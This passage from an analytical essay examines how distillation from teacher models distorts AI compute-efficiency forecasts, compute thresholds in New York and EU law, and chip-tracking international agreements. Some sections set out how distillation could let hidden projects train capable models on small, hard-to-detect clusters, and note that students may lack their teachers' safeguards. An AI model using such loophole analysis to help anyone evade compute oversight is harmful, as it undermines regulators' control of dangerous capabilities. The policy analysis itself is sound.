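The difference between a one-time gain and a growth rate also affects forecasts based on compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that better methods come from compute spent on experiments. In their model, if a developer's research compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks its AI agents can complete also grows half as fast (on a logarithmic scale). Using OpenAI's own spending projections, they expect agents to reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, while a simple extrapolation gives 2029. This model is reasonable for a developer that makes its own progress. But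 a follower can jump ahead or stall with no change in its own compute, so a relationship between compute and task length fitted to a follower's history could have the wrong slope.

### Leaders that teach themselves

A leading company has no stronger outside model to copy, but it can train one and keep it internal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it trains a teacher with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then releases a student trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the multiplier is again 4, the student is as good as an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A database will list the student at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although reaching this capability for the first time took 3.5 × 10²⁶, seven times as much. If the company used the teacher to train four such students and divided the teacher's compute evenly among them, each student's total would be 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still two and a half times the listed figure.

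The company's releases will seem to show an extra fourfold software gain in the year it adopts this method. After that, the released models can keep improving at the old rate only if the internal teacher does too. Someone forecasting the releases therefore needs to know about the company's largest training runs, whose models it may not release.

Anthropic has had unreleased models that could have taught its released ones. 机器之心 reports that the figures Kaplan published include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest one on sale. But an unreleased model may just be the next product. Vladimir Nesov, an outsider, guesses in a reply to backslashN that the best of the three is a candidate for the next Fable. He also guesses that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the pretrained version of Mythos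 5.

A developer may save more by distilling its own models than a follower can by distilling from outside. Epoch AI gives the example of Llama 4, for which Meta trained some smaller models alongside a much larger one, using as much data for the smaller models as for the large one. A customer who buys text from a finished model would find that hard to reproduce.

The same uncertainty affects the recent speed-up at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after around April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with reasoning models and more RL, which may fully explain it. If companies also began to rely on internal teachers then, part of the faster growth was a one-time gain, and extrapolating it would overestimate future progress.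 No public data separate the effect of internal teachers from that of reasoning models and RL.

### How long followers can keep a good teacher

A leader can restrict who uses its strongest model, or wait before selling access to it. In the model above, a short wait has no effect. The follower is already 3.4 months behind, so a three-month-old teacher is still stronger than the student it can produce. A six-month wait increases the lag to six months, and after 8.5 months the teacher no longer helps the follower. Real followers also need time to collect text and train on it. But long delays cost the leader sales, so a company would probably reserve them for a few especially dangerous models.

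Interconnected describes the loss of teacher models as only a temporary setback and predicts that restricted release will change little. The essay also suggests that a country trying to keep a competitor behind might do well to allow some distillation, because a student can't become more capable than its teacher. That would make sense if copying discouraged followers from building their own data and RL. But followers can do both at once, and the essay concedes that the people building the student can learn enough to overtake the leader.

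Hiding reasoning traces should lower the multiplier, because a student trained only on answers has less to learn from. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) finds that technical defences, including hidden reasoning, tend to work poorly once the student is trained with RL.

Open-weight models are the obvious substitute for closed teacher models. They are about four months behind the closed leaders on average, so a follower that learned only from them would be about as close to the leaders as one with a 3.4-month lag. But many of the best open-weight models come from followers. If all of those followers lost their closed teachers at once, their open-weight models would gradually fall further behind. Open-weight models would then remain good teachers only as long as some open developer could keep up on its own.

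The supply also depends on business decisions that change often. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others, and that Baidu switched to open release with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example.

RL could shorten the effect from another direction. Let r be the share of an ordinary model's training compute that goes into RL and that no teacher can replace, and let m be the saving on the rest. The overall multiplier is

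M = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/m)

With m = 4, the multiplier is 4 if r is zero, 2.3 if r is a quarter and 1.6 if r is a half. The follower's lag would be 3.4 months if r is zero, 5.4 months if r is a quarter and 6.7 months if r is a half.

However, a teacher can also make RL more productive. Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on the same mathematics questions by distillation, RL, or both in sequence. RL alone nearly always beat distillation alone. DeepSeek's experiment with a 32-billion-parameter student had the opposite result, perhaps because DeepSeek's teacher was far stronger. Distillation followed by RL did best. Distillation increased the number of problems the student could solve at least once in many attempts, which gave RL more successes to reinforce. The researchers tested the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, so the size of the benefit in a leading model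 is unknown. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat all RL compute as irreplaceable.

### How fast dangerous capabilities spread

Governments want to know how long they have between the first model that can, for example, help substantially with a cyberattack and the point when many groups could train one. In an older projection, CNAS, an American think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly 4× a year, through better algorithms and cheaper hardware combined.

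The answer depends heavily on whether the later groups have a teacher. Suppose the first model with some capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP and a small group can afford 10²⁴:

| Fall in the compute needed | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 6× a year, no teacher | 3.9 |
| 6× a year, and a one-time fourfold saving | 3.1 |
| 6× a year, and a one-time hundredfold saving | 1.3 |
| 16× a year | 2.5 |
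| 60× a year | 1.7 |

A fourfold saving brings the date forward by about nine months. The last two rows use catch-up rates, which already include any contribution from distillation, so adding a saving to them would count distillation twice.

The table includes a hundredfold row because a dangerous capability may be narrow, and the largest savings have come on narrow tests. Javaheri and colleagues also warn that a student may not have its teacher's safeguards. But a provider that refuses dangerous requests gives followers little relevant text to train on, and small students are bad at absorbing facts. A skill that depends on specialist knowledge should therefore spread more slowly than competition mathematics has.

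If someone openly releases a model with the capability, the table no longer applies, because nobody else has to train anything. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run. For such a capability, the lag of open-weight models is a better basis for a forecast than any estimate of training efficiency.

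### Compute thresholds in law

New York's RAISE Act originally took teacher models into account. When the governor signed it in December 2025, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, it also covered smaller models with similar capabilities that a developer had trained on the outputs of such a model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments in March removed the distillation provision. From January 2027, the law will define a frontier model as California does, as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and RL.

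Most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so many of them probably fall outside that definition, whether or not they had an internal teacher. But the dropped clause would have been hard to enforce. A developer that copied in secret would be unlikely to report it, and a regulator would have to decide which capabilities count as similar. The $5 million minimum might also have excluded student models like DeepSeek's, which cost a few thousand dollars to fine-tune, unless the cost of pretraining their base models counted.

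Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe a related gap in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. A company could train a teacher above the compute threshold, never release it, and sell a student that stays below the threshold. They propose either regulating every student whose teacher was above the threshold or making the threshold about ten times lower for models trained this way. The second option would lower the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP for these models.

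The factor of ten looks too high for a general rule. Much of the evidence for it compares the sizes of student and teacher models rather than the compute used to train them. One chart comparing distilled and ordinary language models shows a reduction in training compute of up to 60%, which is a multiplier of up to 2.5. Nearly every developer now trains on some synthetic text, so a lower threshold for developers who use a teacher model could in practice apply to everyone.

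Existing rules also cover some of the gap. Cooley reports that large developers in New York will have to send the regulator regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU's AI Act may apply to models that a company never releases. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that a smaller version of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose under the European guidelines if the larger one did. Only the basic duties carry over, however. The stricter duties for systemic risk depend on the smaller model's own compute, although the Commission can also designate a model directly. The European Commission (2025) exempts the training of teacher models from that compute count for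 now, but notes that its list of exemptions may change as the technology does.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If distillation gives a multiplier of 4, a student trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match an ordinary model at the threshold, so the number of equally capable models would be larger than the number above the threshold.

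Compute is still useful to regulators because they can estimate it before anyone has trained the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures, and distillation strengthens the case for including capability tests. Pretraining loss, which Pachocki has proposed as a basis for voluntary limits, would be a poor substitute because, as Kaplan notes, it doesn't reflect RL.

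### Agreements that count chips

Some proposed international agreements would limit training by tracking chips. Under the plan Barnett analyses, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Companies could keep running existing models.

As methods improve, training a model of a given capability takes less compute, so the agreement's compute limit has to fall. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, but the highest rates include student models whose teachers already had the capability in question. If the agreement works, nobody will have trained a dangerous model that could serve as a teacher, so the compute needed for the first one should fall at a rate closer to that of frontier progress. Running an existing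 model to produce training text would be legal, but the text could mostly help others reach a level that the agreement already considers safe.

This argument fails once a dangerous model exists and outsiders can use it. Suppose a comparable model would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train without a teacher. About 13,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of full speed, could train it in three months. If a teacher cut the compute fourfold, about 3,200 chips would be enough, and a cluster that size would be much easier to hide. A group that already had a good base model and the teacher's text might need far less compute. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took about as much as one H100 can supply in two months, which is too little for data-centre inspections to detect.

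The news about Claude's training compute has made some people more pessimistic about these agreements. backslashN calls it "really bad news" for plans that depend on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters may be closer to dangerous capabilities than the planners assumed. Another commenter concludes that a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on where the danger begins. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and this year's better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP.

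Internal distillation is another reason to be cautious about the pessimistic reading. If a larger internal teacher cut the compute needed to train a Claude model by a factor of 4, to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a secret project would need 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to match that model unless it could get the teacher's outputs. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much its models depend on such teachers, so a government that wants a safe limit should probably assume that the low figures reflect better methods rather than distillation.

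Inspectors would also have to look beyond the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-funded developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share may grow. Barnett considers the chips easier to track than this suggests, because most AI compute is in relatively few large data centres. If dangerous models already existed, an agreement would have to monitor who runs them as well as who trains new ones, which Barnett expects to be much harder.

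### Two rates and a counting convention

A forecaster should therefore report one rate for matching existing models and another for going beyond them, and specify what the compute figures include. The choice depends on the question:

| Question | Rate to use | Compute to count |
|---|---|---|
| When will a leader reach a new capability? | Frontier | The final training run, the generation of synthetic data, and any internal teacher |
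| When can a small developer match a model whose outputs it can get? | Catch-up | The student's training and the generation of its data |
| When could a secret project match a model it can't use? | Frontier, as an approximation | Everything the project would have to train itself |

For example, a forecaster might report progress of about 6× a year at the frontier (Ho and colleagues' range is 1× to 50×) and about 20× a year for catch-up (Scher's range is 2× to 200×). Both figures come from databases that count the final training run but not the teacher models. The catch-up figure also assumes that followers will still have teachers as good as those they had when Scher collected the data.
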